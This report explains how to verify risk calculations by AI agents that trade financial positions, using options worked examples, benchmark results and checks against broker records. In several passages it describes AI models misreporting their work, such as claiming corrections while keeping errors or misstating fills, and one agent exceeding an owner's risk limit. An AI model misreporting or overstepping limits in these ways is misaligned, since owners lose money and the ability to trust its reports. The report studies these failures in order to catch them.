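# Verifying risk calculations performed by AI agents that manage financial positions

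## AI agents, positions and the risk measures they report

An AI agent that manages financial positions uses an AI model to read market and account data, operate software tools, and place or propose trades with little human input at each step. Its book is the full set of positions it holds. The agent also calculates how much the book could lose and uses the result to decide whether to buy protection, add to a trade, or leave the book unchanged. It usually reports the same figure to whoever is responsible for the account.

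Reported risk is the figure the agent states, and actual risk is the risk the positions in the account carry. A silent error occurs when the two differ but nothing in the report looks wrong, because a wrong number has the same form as a right one. Verifying a risk calculation means checking, without relying on the agent, whether reported and actual risk agree.

### From market data to orders

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into four parts. Perception takes in prices, news, charts and the state of the account. Memory holds the current context and a record of earlier trades. Reasoning uses both parts to propose a trade, which the agent may test by planning ahead or by reviewing its own argument. Execution turns the decision into market orders under risk constraints, and the outcome feeds back into the next round.

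An agent calculates a risk figure from what it has read about its positions and uses that figure in deciding on its next order, so a mistake in the figure can become a mistake in the account. The model may do the arithmetic in its own text, in code it writes for the task, or by calling an established pricing library. Even when it calls a library, the model often still chooses which positions to include, in what quantities and in what units.

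There is a lot of research on these systems, but it does not yet closely reflect trading in a live account. Xia and colleagues found that in 80 of 185 studies, the system issued trades and the researchers evaluated them on historical data, in simulation or in a real market. Only 47 of those 80 studies reported explicit transaction costs.

### Who uses such agents in late 2026

AI agents that manage financial positions are most visible to the public in retail brokerage. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform, and on 29 September it announced agents built into its app. By then, Robinhood (2026) reported, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, though a tool use need not be a trade. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*,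 puts the broker's customer base at roughly 29 million and names eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that let users connect their own agents.

The sums are still small. Robinhood's chief executive said on the October earnings call that agent accounts held more than $250 million (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). That is on the order of $1,700 an account. The agent can reach only the money in its dedicated account, and it needs the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns this setting off. Robinhood has also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. If approval is off and a Loop is running, the agent can trade on a calculation that no person has seen.

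Customers bear the loss if an agent's risk calculation is wrong. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of five platforms and found that all five place investment-decision risk on the customer. Robinhood's terms also state that the company does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Webull, another broker, makes users solely responsible for verifying order details and monitoring positions, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (2026). Most of the people who must do this checking have no risk department. Some run trading algorithms that an AI model wrote for them, as Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes.

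Professional managers are more cautious about handing over decisions. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers early in 2026 and found that 55% had integrated AI into the investment process of at least one strategy. Only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous investment recommendations or trades (InvestmentNews, *Most asset managers are using AI*, 2026).

Hedge funds show the same split, with a few exceptions at the autonomous end. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024, counting any fund whose stated strategy uses AI to predict prices or generate signals. That category is much broader than funds that use agents. Man Group, a large manager, has agents that devise trading strategies, but human committees still vet them, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies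 from agentic AI*. AI handles every trade at Standard Signal, a New York fund profiled in Knab's *No human in the loop* (2026).

Banks still keep agents out of some pricing work, such as calculating XVAs, the valuation adjustments that add the costs of counterparty credit risk, funding and capital to the price of a derivative. *Agentic AI for XVAs still five years away, experts say* reports that practitioners could wait up to five years for full use of agents in this work, and that they name validation, accountability and regulatory readiness as the obstacles. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) interviewed traders who gave the danger of rogue agents as one reason they expect their jobs to last.

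DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm consider hedging and the management of risk positions ready to be automated, according to *AI could shrink trader roles*. One speaker in the article wonders about replacing ten traders with "eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager". The risk manager would need to know which of the agents' risk figures are reliable.

### The risk measures, on one small book

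Suppose an agent sells 1,000 call contracts on a stock trading at $100. A call gives its buyer the right to buy the stock at a fixed price, the strike. These calls are at the money, meaning the strike equals today's price, and they expire in one month. Each contract covers 100 shares, the standard size for US stock options. The stock's annual volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) is 20%, and the interest rate is zero.

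The standard Black–Scholes formula then fits in a few lines. N is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

d₁ = ½ × 0.20 × √(1/12) = 0.0289

N(d₁) = 0.5115

Call price = $100 × (2 × 0.5115 − 1) = $2.30 per share

The simplified price formula applies because the option is at the money and the interest rate is zero. The agent collects about $230,300 for the whole sale.

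Notional is the market value of the assets that a contract refers to, as opposed to the price paid for the contract:

1,000 contracts × 100 shares × $100 = $10,000,000

This is more than forty times the cash exchanged, so the price of an options position is a poor measure of its size.

Delta is how much a position's value changes when the underlying price moves by one unit. For a call under these assumptions it equals N(d₁), so each call gains about 51 cents when the stock rises by a dollar. The agent has sold the calls, so its delta is negative:

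−0.5115 × 100,000 shares = −51,150 (rounded)

Hedging means taking a position whose gains offset the losses on another. Here the agent can buy 51,150 shares. If the stock then rises by a dollar, to a first approximation the two sides cancel:

+$51,150 on the shares − $51,150 on the calls = $0

A book in this state is delta-neutral. It stays neutral only while the stock stays near $100, because delta itself moves. Gamma measures how fast. Each call here has a gamma of 0.0691 per dollar, so for the whole position:

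0.0691 × 100,000 shares ≈ 6,900 shares of delta for each $1 move

After a $1 rise in the stock, the calls behave like about 58,050 shares, but the hedge still holds 51,150. The loss from this mismatch is roughly half of gamma times the square of the move, or about $3,450 for a $1 move. Because the move is squared, the hedged seller loses whether the stock rises or falls, and doubling the move quadruples the loss. In exchange, the seller earns time decay, the value an option loses as expiry approaches, which is about $5,500 a day on this book.

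Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that should be exceeded only with a stated probability over a stated period. It is easiest to see on plain stock. Take 100,000 shares worth $10 million. With 252 trading days in a year, the daily standard deviation is 20% ÷ √252 = 1.26%, and under a normal distribution the worst 1% of days lie more than 2.326 standard deviations down:

One-day 99% VaR = 2.326 × 1.26% × $10,000,000 ≈ $293,000

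VaR marks where the bad days begin and gives no information on how bad they get. Expected shortfall fills part of that gap. It is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, and for the worst 2.5% of a normal distribution that average lies 2.338 standard deviations out:

One-day 97.5% expected shortfall = 2.338 × 1.26% × $10,000,000 ≈ $295,000

The two results are nearly equal because the normal curve has thin tails. Real stock returns have fatter tails, which usually make expected shortfall the larger of the two.

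### The missing multiplier

In option data, the quoted price is per share, the quantity is in contracts, and the hedge is in shares. Converting between contracts and shares requires a factor of 100, which is often missing from the line of data that the agent reads.

Now let the agent leave that factor out. It treats 1,000 contracts as options on 1,000 shares, computes a delta of −511.5, buys 512 shares and reports a neutral book. Then it calculates VaR on the same footing. A hedged seller loses in both directions, so the worst 1% of days split into half a percent of large rises and half a percent of large falls. The relevant move is therefore 2.576 standard deviations, or $3.245:

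Reported VaR = ½ × 0.0691 × 1,000 × 3.245² ≈ $364

The account really holds short calls on 100,000 shares, with 512 shares against them. Its delta is −51,151 + 512 = −50,639. This book loses on rises only, so the whole 1% lies on one side, and the relevant move is 2.326 standard deviations, or $2.931:

Loss from delta = 50,639 × 2.931 ≈ $148,400

Loss from gamma = ½ × 6,907 × 2.931² ≈ $29,700

Actual VaR ≈ $178,100

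These figures are approximations that use delta and gamma and ignore time decay. Repricing the calls checks the approximation. With the stock at $102.93, each call is worth $4.089, up $1.786 from $2.303. On 100,000 shares that is a loss of $178,600, less a gain of $1,500 on the 512 shares, or about $177,100. Repricing the agent's version of the book gives about $355 instead of $364. By either method, the reported VaR is near $360 and the actual VaR is about $178,000. A day's time decay would reduce the actual figure by about $5,500 and the reported one by about $55.

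| | Agent's report | Actual account | Correctly hedged book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares under the calls sold | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shares held | 512 | 512 | 51,150 |
| Notional of the calls | $100,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Net delta | about 0 | −50,639 | about 0 |
| One-day 99% VaR | $364 | $178,100 | $36,400 |

The last column shows why the gap is nearly 500-fold when the missing factor is only 100. If the agent had hedged properly and made the error only in its report, actual VaR would have been $36,400, a hundred times the reported figure. But the agent made the same error in the order, so the account lacks 99% of its hedge, which multiplies the risk by a further factor of almost five.

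The agent's report is internally consistent. The 512 shares offset the delta it computed, and $364 is a fair VaR for the book it describes. A reader who starts from the same 1,000 and checks the agent's working line by line will agree with each step. The example does not depend on how often current AI models make slips of this kind, which is an empirical question.

### Three ways a risk figure can fail

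In the multiplier error, the measure was suitable but the agent miscalculated its value. Such errors can come from a wrong unit or formula, a stale price, or a position that does not exist. Finder describes a December 2025 study in which an agent kept making decisions as though it still held a position it had sold. Recomputing the figure from the broker's own records can catch errors like these.

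A risk measure can also be calculated correctly but be incomplete. The correctly hedged book's VaR of $36,400 assumes that volatility stays at 20% and that the stock's moves follow a normal distribution. If the market starts to price the options at 30% volatility, the book loses about $115,000 even if the stock does not move. If the company receives a takeover bid overnight and the stock opens at $110, the book loses about $271,000. Recalculating the VaR on the same assumptions gives $36,400 again, so it does not reveal these risks. Calling the book "delta-neutral" has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it correctly describes the book's delta as zero but leaves out gamma.

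Finally, an agent can correctly report an adequate risk measure and still disobey its owner's limit on it. Suppose the owner tells the agent to keep one-day VaR below $40,000. The agent correctly reports $36,400, then sells and hedges another 500 contracts for the extra premium, which takes VaR to about $54,600. It may report that figure correctly too. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal an error, so someone has to compare the orders with the instruction, or a cap outside the agent has to block the sale. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, described a similar risk in its 2026 oversight report, according to Finder. It cautioned that a misaligned reward function could lead an agent to optimise for decisions that hurt investors.

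It can be hard to tell from a loss alone what kind of error caused it. In February 2026 a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee had built days earlier, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, about $250,000 by its own account. Finder treats the episode as a misread instruction, but a wrong figure for the bot's balance could have led to the same transfer, as could entering the wrong amount after calculating the right one. Telling these errors apart requires a record of what the agent read, computed and ordered. Even large institutions don't always keep such records. Risk.net's topic page *Large language models (LLMs)* lists a benchmarking study in which a third of banks kept no logs for their generative AI models.

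## How AI models get risk wrong and how sure they sound

The strongest AI models now solve about nine in ten self-contained risk problems completely, while the weakest small models solve fewer than one in ten. An agent that manages financial positions has a harder job, because it must also find the inputs, call the right tool and act on the result. Agents did much worse in the tests closest to that job, though those tests are small and mostly used older models. How sure a model sounds has so far been a poor guide to whether it is right.

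### Risk problems on paper

In *RiskReason*, Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues (2026) tested eleven model configurations on 205 problems in financial risk management, on topics such as credit, collateral, liquidity and bank capital. They wrote the problems by hand with invented figures, so the models are unlikely to have seen the exact questions before. The 175 "standard" problems test one mechanism or a simple combination. The other 30 "long-horizon" problems chain several mechanisms, so that the result of one step changes the next.

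In one long-horizon problem, a bank holds $60 million of bonds and yields rise by 1.2 percentage points. The bonds have a modified duration of 5.2, which means their price falls by roughly 5.2% for each one-point rise in yield. The bank has borrowed $48 million against the bonds and must keep collateral worth 125% of the loan.

Loss on the bonds = $60m × 5.2 × 0.012 = $3.744m

Collateral left = $60m − $3.744m = $56.256m

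Cash the lender demands = 1.25 × $48m − $56.256m = $3.744m

The bank has $4 million in cash, so paying leaves it with $0.256 million. It must keep at least $1.5 million, so it borrows another $1.244 million. That takes its total debt to $80.744 million against $20 million of equity, a ratio of 4.04, which breaches the leverage limit of 4. A model that stops checking once the loan has restored the minimum cash will miss the breach.

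Each configuration had one attempt at each problem and passed that problem only if every required part of its answer matched the reference.

| Model configuration | All problems | Standard | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.4% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.9% | 82.3% | 86.7% |
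| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 44.9% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 44.9% | 49.7% | 16.7% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 28.8% | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 6.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The order of the top models means little. On the 204 problems that both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted, Claude alone solved ten and Astra alone solved five. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. The gap between the top six models and the bottom five is far too large to be due to chance. Specialised training did not close that gap. Fin-o1-8B, a small model tuned for financial reasoning, solved one of 30 long-horizon problems.

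Even a 90% pass rate is worrying for a figure that an agent recalculates all day. If failures were independent, a model that passes 90.2% of such problems would get ten in a row right only about 36% of the time. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the strict scoring also fails answers with sound conclusions. In one long-horizon problem, Claude and both Gemini models got the central cash and borrowing figures right but left out or misworded some descriptions of events. Longer answers also give models more chances to make mistakes. Across all eleven configurations, the pass rate was 64.9% on standard problems with one to three outputs and 47.1% on those with ten or more.

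Some of the reference answers are in doubt. Yousefi and colleagues flagged one problem that contains conflicting definitions of leverage and another that allows more than one convention for a median. Every configuration failed one problem on vector autoregression, a statistical model of several time series at once, but the team had not yet replicated that problem's reference values. One of Claude's failures happened because its response hit the length limit.

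Each model attempted each problem only once, so the scores do not show how consistent its answers are. No human risk managers took the test, so nobody knows whether a professional would score above or below 90%. The models also worked from text alone. A pricing library would have prevented some arithmetic errors, but an agent managing a real account must find the inputs that these problems supply.

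### Correct figures, wrong conclusions

The most awkward failures for someone checking an agent are those in which the model calculated the right number and then misused it. In one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had to estimate the probability that a borrower would default. It updated an earlier estimate with new evidence and got 13.39%, then calculated a stressed probability (one for bad conditions) of 23.62%. The problem set a monitoring threshold of 15% for the stressed probability.

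Required comparison: 23.62% > 15%, a breach

The model's comparison: 13.39% < 15%, no breach

The model reported no breach, although the stressed probability was more than eight percentage points above the limit. Someone who recalculated both probabilities would get the same results and could easily approve the report.

An agent could make the same mistake on the options book. Suppose the owner's $40,000 limit applies to VaR at a stressed volatility of 30%. The correctly hedged book has a VaR of $36,400 at today's 20% volatility and about $54,500 at 30%, not counting the loss from the rise in volatility itself. The agent could calculate both figures correctly, compare the first with the limit and report that the book complies. To catch this, a checker has to read the limit's definition to see which figure it applies to.

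Yousefi and colleagues describe several failures of this kind. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna calculated that a bank's core capital was falling, yet accepted a claim that the bank was building up capital. Phi-4 proposed asset sales to bring a bank back to its 6% minimum capital ratio, but the sales would have left the ratio near 5.61%. In one problem, DianJin got 24 of 25 fields right, which would be a score of 96% based on the share of correct fields, but it gave the amount the bank could pay out as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million.

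The reverse also happened when GPT-6 Luna understated a credit exposure but still correctly decided to escalate the case. A sensible decision is therefore weak evidence that the number behind it is correct. The team picked these cases as illustrations and did not review every failure equally closely, so the relative frequency of each kind is unknown.

### Calculating with tools

Code or a pricing library should remove most arithmetic errors, but not errors in the inputs that the model supplies.

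*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a Python environment, a Black–Scholes pricing tool and a risk tool that calculates VaR, and set them nine options tasks. Part of the score was for profit and loss, such as a trade's maximum loss or break-even price. Another part was for the Greeks, the sensitivities of an option's value, including delta, gamma, theta (time decay) and vega (sensitivity to volatility). Each Greek had to be within 5% of the reference.

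The models scored between 80 and 93 out of 100 on profit and loss but only between 18 and 53 on the Greeks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 36.7 on the Greeks, and the best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, got 53.3. Profit and loss at expiry takes only simple arithmetic on strikes and premiums, but the Greeks also need a volatility and a time to expiry in the right units. The pricing tool could calculate the Greeks, so Yuan and colleagues suspect that the models passed it the wrong expiry dates or volatilities, or misread its output, which would be the same kind of failure as the missing multiplier.

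The 5% tolerance is not especially strict. On the options book, a 5% error in delta leaves about 2,560 shares unhedged. A $1 move in the wrong direction then costs about $2,560 on top of the $3,450 loss from gamma.

Nine tasks with one run per model are thin evidence, and an AI model did some of the grading. When three models graded the same GPT-5.2 answers, the overall options score varied by 6.4 points, which is much too little to explain the average 54-point gap between scores on profit and loss and scores on the Greeks. The bigger problem is that GPT-5.2 is a generation behind the GPT-6 models that did well on the paper problems, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

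*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) measured how much ready-made procedures help. Nine models worked on investment tasks built around 30 large American stocks. They worked first with no finance tools or instructions, then with procedures written by people and validated scripts, and finally with procedures they had to write themselves before starting. The table gives average scores on the risk tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaves out one model that almost never finished.

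| Task | No procedures or finance tools | Validated scripts and procedures | Model's own procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating losses in a stress scenario | 0.017 | 0.281 | 0.027 |
| Identifying the main risks | 0.023 | 0.332 | 0.055 |
| Checking a portfolio against its mandate | 0.597 | 0.775 | 0.651 |
| Choosing trades to restore compliance | 0.438 | 0.558 | 0.478 |

The scripts made a large difference, while the models' own procedures had little effect. Even with the scripts, the models did poorly at stress testing. Bek and colleagues repeated the comparison with a slightly different set of models in a different agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. There the average score on risk tasks rose from 0.325 to 0.785, compared with 0.269 to 0.486 in the first framework. A model's score in one product may therefore be a poor guide to its score in another.

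Pilot runs suggested that some of the errors arose because the models could set up a calculation but could not reliably copy a large block of numbers into a tool. A covariance matrix, which records how each pair of stocks moves together, has 900 entries for 30 stocks. When a model wrote the matrix out again as input for an optimiser, some of the last digits changed, which changed the optimal portfolio. The researchers' scripts avoid this by taking the numbers directly from the source data. Anyone verifying an agent's calculation may want to check whether its inputs were loaded this way or written out by the model.

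Direct tests of agents calculating VaR with a tool can be very simple. In one from *Vibe-Trading* (2026), the agent must read ten returns between −8% and 5%, calculate historical VaR at 80% confidence and save the result with a report. Historical VaR uses past returns directly, without assuming a normal distribution. With ten returns at 80% confidence, the answer is the second-worst return, the third-worst or a value between them, depending on the convention. Passing shows that an agent can follow the procedure, which is much simpler than measuring the risk of a portfolio of options.

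### Hedging over a year of trading

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as options traders in a simulation that replayed the 2025 markets. In the hedging task, the models had to protect holdings in five assets by buying puts. A put gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it gains value when the asset's price falls. The researchers compared each result with holding the same assets without options.

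Hedging lowered the returns of all eight models by 3.05 to 13.65 percentage points. For seven of them, it also reduced the maximum drawdown, the largest fall in the portfolio's value from a peak, by 1.45 to 9.19 points. For the eighth, Qwen3-235B, hedging lowered the return by 7.25 points and increased the maximum drawdown by 0.52 points.

Protection costs money, so a lower return does not by itself mean that a model hedged badly. A better comparison is a fixed rule that always bought puts with an absolute delta of 0.30. The rule gave up about as much return as the models did on average, but reduced the drawdown about twice as much. The models' choice of contracts looked reasonable, with strikes mostly a little below the market price. The models gained during the decline of February and March, then lost those gains by continuing to renew short-dated puts after prices had steadied. The test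 covered only one year and five assets, and Luo and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

Llama-3.3-70B made a more basic mistake by failing to keep the set number of shares it was supposed to hold alongside its puts. On four of the five assets, it held too few shares for between 58 and 246 of the 250 trading days, and on each of those four it held none at some point. Puts without the shares are a bet that the price will fall, so a report that called this position "hedged equity" would have been wrong for much of the year.

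In the earnings task, where the models traded around company results, the gap between intended and actual exposure was milder. Many positions were nominally bets on volatility, but for seven of the eight models they became exposed to the direction of the price while the agent held them. That exposure earned between $239 and $1,166 per case on average. These figures are rough, because for several models the part of the result that the Greeks could not explain was many times larger.

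The researchers also withheld information from three of the models in a task that involved trading options that expired the same day. In one version, they removed the Greeks and price data at several time scales. Completed trades per session fell from 29.5 to 4.4, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no trades in 95.8% of its sessions. Average maximum drawdown fell from 4.4% to 1.0%, but only because the agents hardly traded. The change in returns was not statistically significant. Because the researchers removed both inputs together, the effect cannot be attributed to the Greeks alone.

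In another version, the agents could not see their own portfolio. They kept trading, though less, at 16.1 trades per session, and average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, with an increase for every model. On this evidence, losing track of positions is more dangerous than lacking the Greeks, which led the agents to mostly stop trading.

### Position size and leverage

*LiveOption* provides less evidence about position size. Its simulator checked every order against margin requirements and position limits, so the results describe only agents working under those checks. Luo and colleagues argue that the checks are essential, because in options "a single unconstrained position can exceed the entire capital budget". The options book illustrates this, since its notional was many times the cash the agent received.

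The closest thing to live evidence is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two fleets of agents that managed capital. A slider fixed the agents' leverage while volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. An unchanged setting can hide a large change in risk, because the VaR of a plain stock position rises in proportion to volatility. On $10 million of stock, the one-day 99% VaR is about $147,000 at 10% volatility and about $835,000 at 57%.

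Another slider controlled the agents' trading posture, and one of its settings accounted for 62% of liquidations (forced closures that happen when an account can no longer support its positions). The record shows no distinguishable difference in decision quality between frontier models over this period. The software around the model mattered more, and a better model would not have helped much if the slider still set the leverage. The fix recommended in the record is to have the trading tool scale leverage to recent volatility.

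### Stated confidence

Models can report a confidence level with each answer. Checking only the low-confidence answers would save a lot of work, but it is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, all about events that took place after the models' training data ended. The models were right 64% to 69% of the time. When they stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

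Nel also ranks the models by calibration, but the ranking is less reliable. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a value below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer. A "no" with 95% confidence was therefore scored as a 95% forecast of "yes". GPT-5.2 came last, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but much of that result may come from this silent error. The error rates above 90% confidence are more reliable because they compare the model's actual answer with the outcome.

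Only eight of the 300 questions were about finance and eleven about cryptocurrency, and all of them asked for forecasts. A model's confidence that it has calculated a VaR correctly could be better or worse calibrated than its confidence in those forecasts.

Trading provides some evidence too. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, six models each received $10,000 of real money on 18 October 2025 to trade perpetual futures on cryptocurrencies, which are contracts with no expiry date that allow leveraged bets in either direction. According to Nof1's own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models saw only numerical data and no news. With each trade, a model had to give its size and leverage, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability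 in Finance*, that stated confidence did not track performance.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that four of the six models in Nof1's trading contest had lost money when the season ended on 3 November. GPT-5 finished last with $4,126. Nof1's founder told ForkLog that the team deliberately made the task hard, because language models handle numerical time series badly. The season lasted just over two weeks, which is too short to tell bad judgement from bad luck in leveraged crypto trading. Nof1 has since expanded the contest to eight systems and four competitions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) found that most systems in such contests lose money, and that they make very different decisions when given identical instructions.

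Overconfidence matters more when it affects the size of a trade, and Ren and colleagues point out that an agent's stated confidence often sets its position size. The Kelly rule is a standard formula for the stake that makes capital grow fastest over many bets. For a bet that pays even money and wins with probability p, the stake is 2p − 1 of the trader's capital. A trader who is right 72% of the time but believes the figure is 90% would therefore stake 80% of their capital instead of 44%.

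Stake at 90% = 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 80% of capital

Stake at 72% = 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 44% of capital

Typical growth per bet, staking 80% = 1.80^0.72 × 0.20^0.28 ≈ 0.973

Typical growth per bet, staking 44% = 1.44^0.72 × 0.56^0.28 ≈ 1.105

With identical forecasts, the overconfident trader loses about 2.7% of capital per bet, while a trader who knows the true odds gains about 10.5%. The 72% win rate is close to GPT-5.2's record on Kalshi questions when it stated more than 90% confidence. These results come from arithmetic alone, and real agents may size their trades quite differently. Ren and colleagues say that no one has yet tested whether miscalibration loses money through position size. A test would need the stated confidence, size and outcome of many trades.

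### Asking for a correction

An AI agent asked to check a figure that looks wrong may say it has fixed the error when it hasn't. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, researchers at Spain's securities regulator, had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in the country's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. When the researchers asked the models to correct errors, the models often replied with a confident correction that kept the original mistake. In one case, a model corrected a company's return on equity in words but went on using the wrong figure. In another, a model showed new calculations but repeated its old final score.

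One model lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty", with no method behind the change. An adjustment like that can make a figure look more carefully calculated without making it more accurate.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because they think such rates depend too much on the prompt and the model version. They saw clear improvement in arithmetic and consistency over the ten months, but errors of every type still occurred in January 2026. They recommend asking for a second pass because it often uncovers impossible averages and skipped steps.

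Asking the agent is therefore useful, but a correct reply does not show that the position is correct. If the owner of the options book asks whether the agent remembered that each contract covers 100 shares, the agent might apologise and correctly restate the delta as −51,150, while the account could still hold only 512 shares.

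## Checking the positions and market data behind the number

Someone has to look at the broker's records to find out whether the account holds 512 shares or 51,150. This check comes before any recalculation, because a correct formula applied to the wrong positions still gives the wrong risk. The reviewer takes the positions from a source outside the agent, matches them line by line with the agent's own record, confirms the terms of each contract, and then checks the age and source of the prices and volatilities.

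### Where wrong answers come from

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 190 runs in which financial agents gave wrong answers to questions about company filings, and classifies each by the earliest cause of its error.

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
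| Figures that differ in unit, entity or basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or outdated period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

In one run, an agent read the wrong table of Walmart's accounts and reported that the company's income from abroad had fallen by 8.9%, when it had grown by 65.6%. Sign errors were rare, though one agent correctly worked out that −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported a $6 million increase. Rerunning the agents' arithmetic would have caught very few of the 190 errors. Yousefi and colleagues could not have found this, because their problems supplied every input.

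The percentages are rough because an AI model labelled each run in a single call and no person validated the labels. Still, the labels would have to be very inaccurate to explain a gap of 145 to 2. The runs also concern filings, and an agent that reads positions through a broker's software may make fewer mistakes of evidence than one searching a long annual report.

### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about a trading agent as an auditor would, by how independent it is of the agent. The table applies their ranking to the options book, from weakest evidence to strongest.

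| Kind of evidence | Example on the options book |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent states that the book is delta-neutral |
| Internal records | A log shows an order for 512 shares |
| Re-performance and stress testing | Someone reruns the agent's calculation, or changes its inputs |
| Model inspection | Someone examines the model's internal workings |
| External confirmation | The broker's statement lists the positions and contract terms |

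A record that the agent can rewrite belongs in the top row, however detailed it is. Many agents update their own position files, so a lot of what looks like bookkeeping ranks lower under this rule.

The ranking doesn't show which questions each kind of evidence can answer. Re-performance ranks above a log, but rerunning the agent's calculation on its own inputs would return $364 again. Inspecting the model might help explain why it dropped the multiplier, but only external confirmation can verify positions, such as the number of shares in the account.

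### Getting the positions from outside the agent

For most customers, the outside source is the broker. A professional firm can also use the clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of a listed derivative and keeps its own record of who owes what. For assets held on a blockchain, anyone can read the balance from the chain.

The checker should fetch this statement directly, through a login that the agent does not use. If the agent supplies the statement, the check relies on the system it is meant to test. Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive the checker can introduce errors, because models sometimes change digits when they copy long tables, as Bek and colleagues saw with covariance matrices.

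Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU and the UK must already make this comparison. The UK text of the rule, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires them to reconcile their own trading logs with information from trading venues, brokers, clearing members and data providers, and to do so in real time if the information arrives in real time. In an answer titled *Algorithmic trading* (2017), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says the comparison should expose discrepancies early and help a firm calculate its actual exposure, particularly if it uses several brokers. The rule covers investment firms, so it does not require a retail customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account to make the comparison.

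### Matching the two records

The checker has to match positions in both directions. Looking up each line of the agent's list in the broker's records will find positions the agent made up, but not ones it left out. Finding those requires looking up each line of the broker's records in the agent's list.

Both lists should also count fills, meaning completed trades. In a fictional example from Ren and colleagues, an agent buys 2,000 shares and then orders another 1,000. The broker fills only 800 of the second order, but the agent records all 1,000, so its book shows 3,000 shares while the broker's shows 2,800.

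*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that ran for weeks on a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. At one point the broker's system returned a success code without an order number. The agent's software logged the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never existed. No automatic check caught this, and the operator found it by reading the journal. The software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

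In another incident, the display showed the time of an order as the time of the trade. The order was placed at 16:27 on a Monday and filled at 9:34 the next morning. A risk figure calculated overnight from that display would have included a position the account did not yet hold.

An agent can also misreport an account whose ledger is correct. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding et al., 2026) rebuilt the cash and positions in 7,299 records from cryptocurrency accounts run by ten models. Every record agreed with the logged fills, but only 90.81% of the agents' structured reports on those accounts were accurate. In one report, the agent wrote that no orders had been executed but gave the number of filled orders as two.

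More than half of the 668 failures behind the 90.81% figure were reports that the software could not read, so they gave no wrong number that someone could have used. Two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 665 of the failures, and the other eight produced three in total. A checker would do better to test the model in use than to assume an error rate of 9%.

The perfect match between the ledger and the fills is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers' own software simulated the fills, so both sides of the comparison came from the same system. Tian and colleagues point out that such a match does not show that a trade took place on an exchange or that the prices were up to date.

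Some platforms run the comparison continuously and act on it. *The Agentic ETF* (2026) describes one, Scalar Field, which adds up the positions of all its trading strategies and compares the total with the broker's holdings. If a strategy's holdings fall below the reconciled level, the platform freezes that strategy and refuses new orders until the records agree. The description relies on the platform's own account. Comparing quantities would also miss the error in the options book, because the quantities there are right.

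### Contract terms and the missing multiplier

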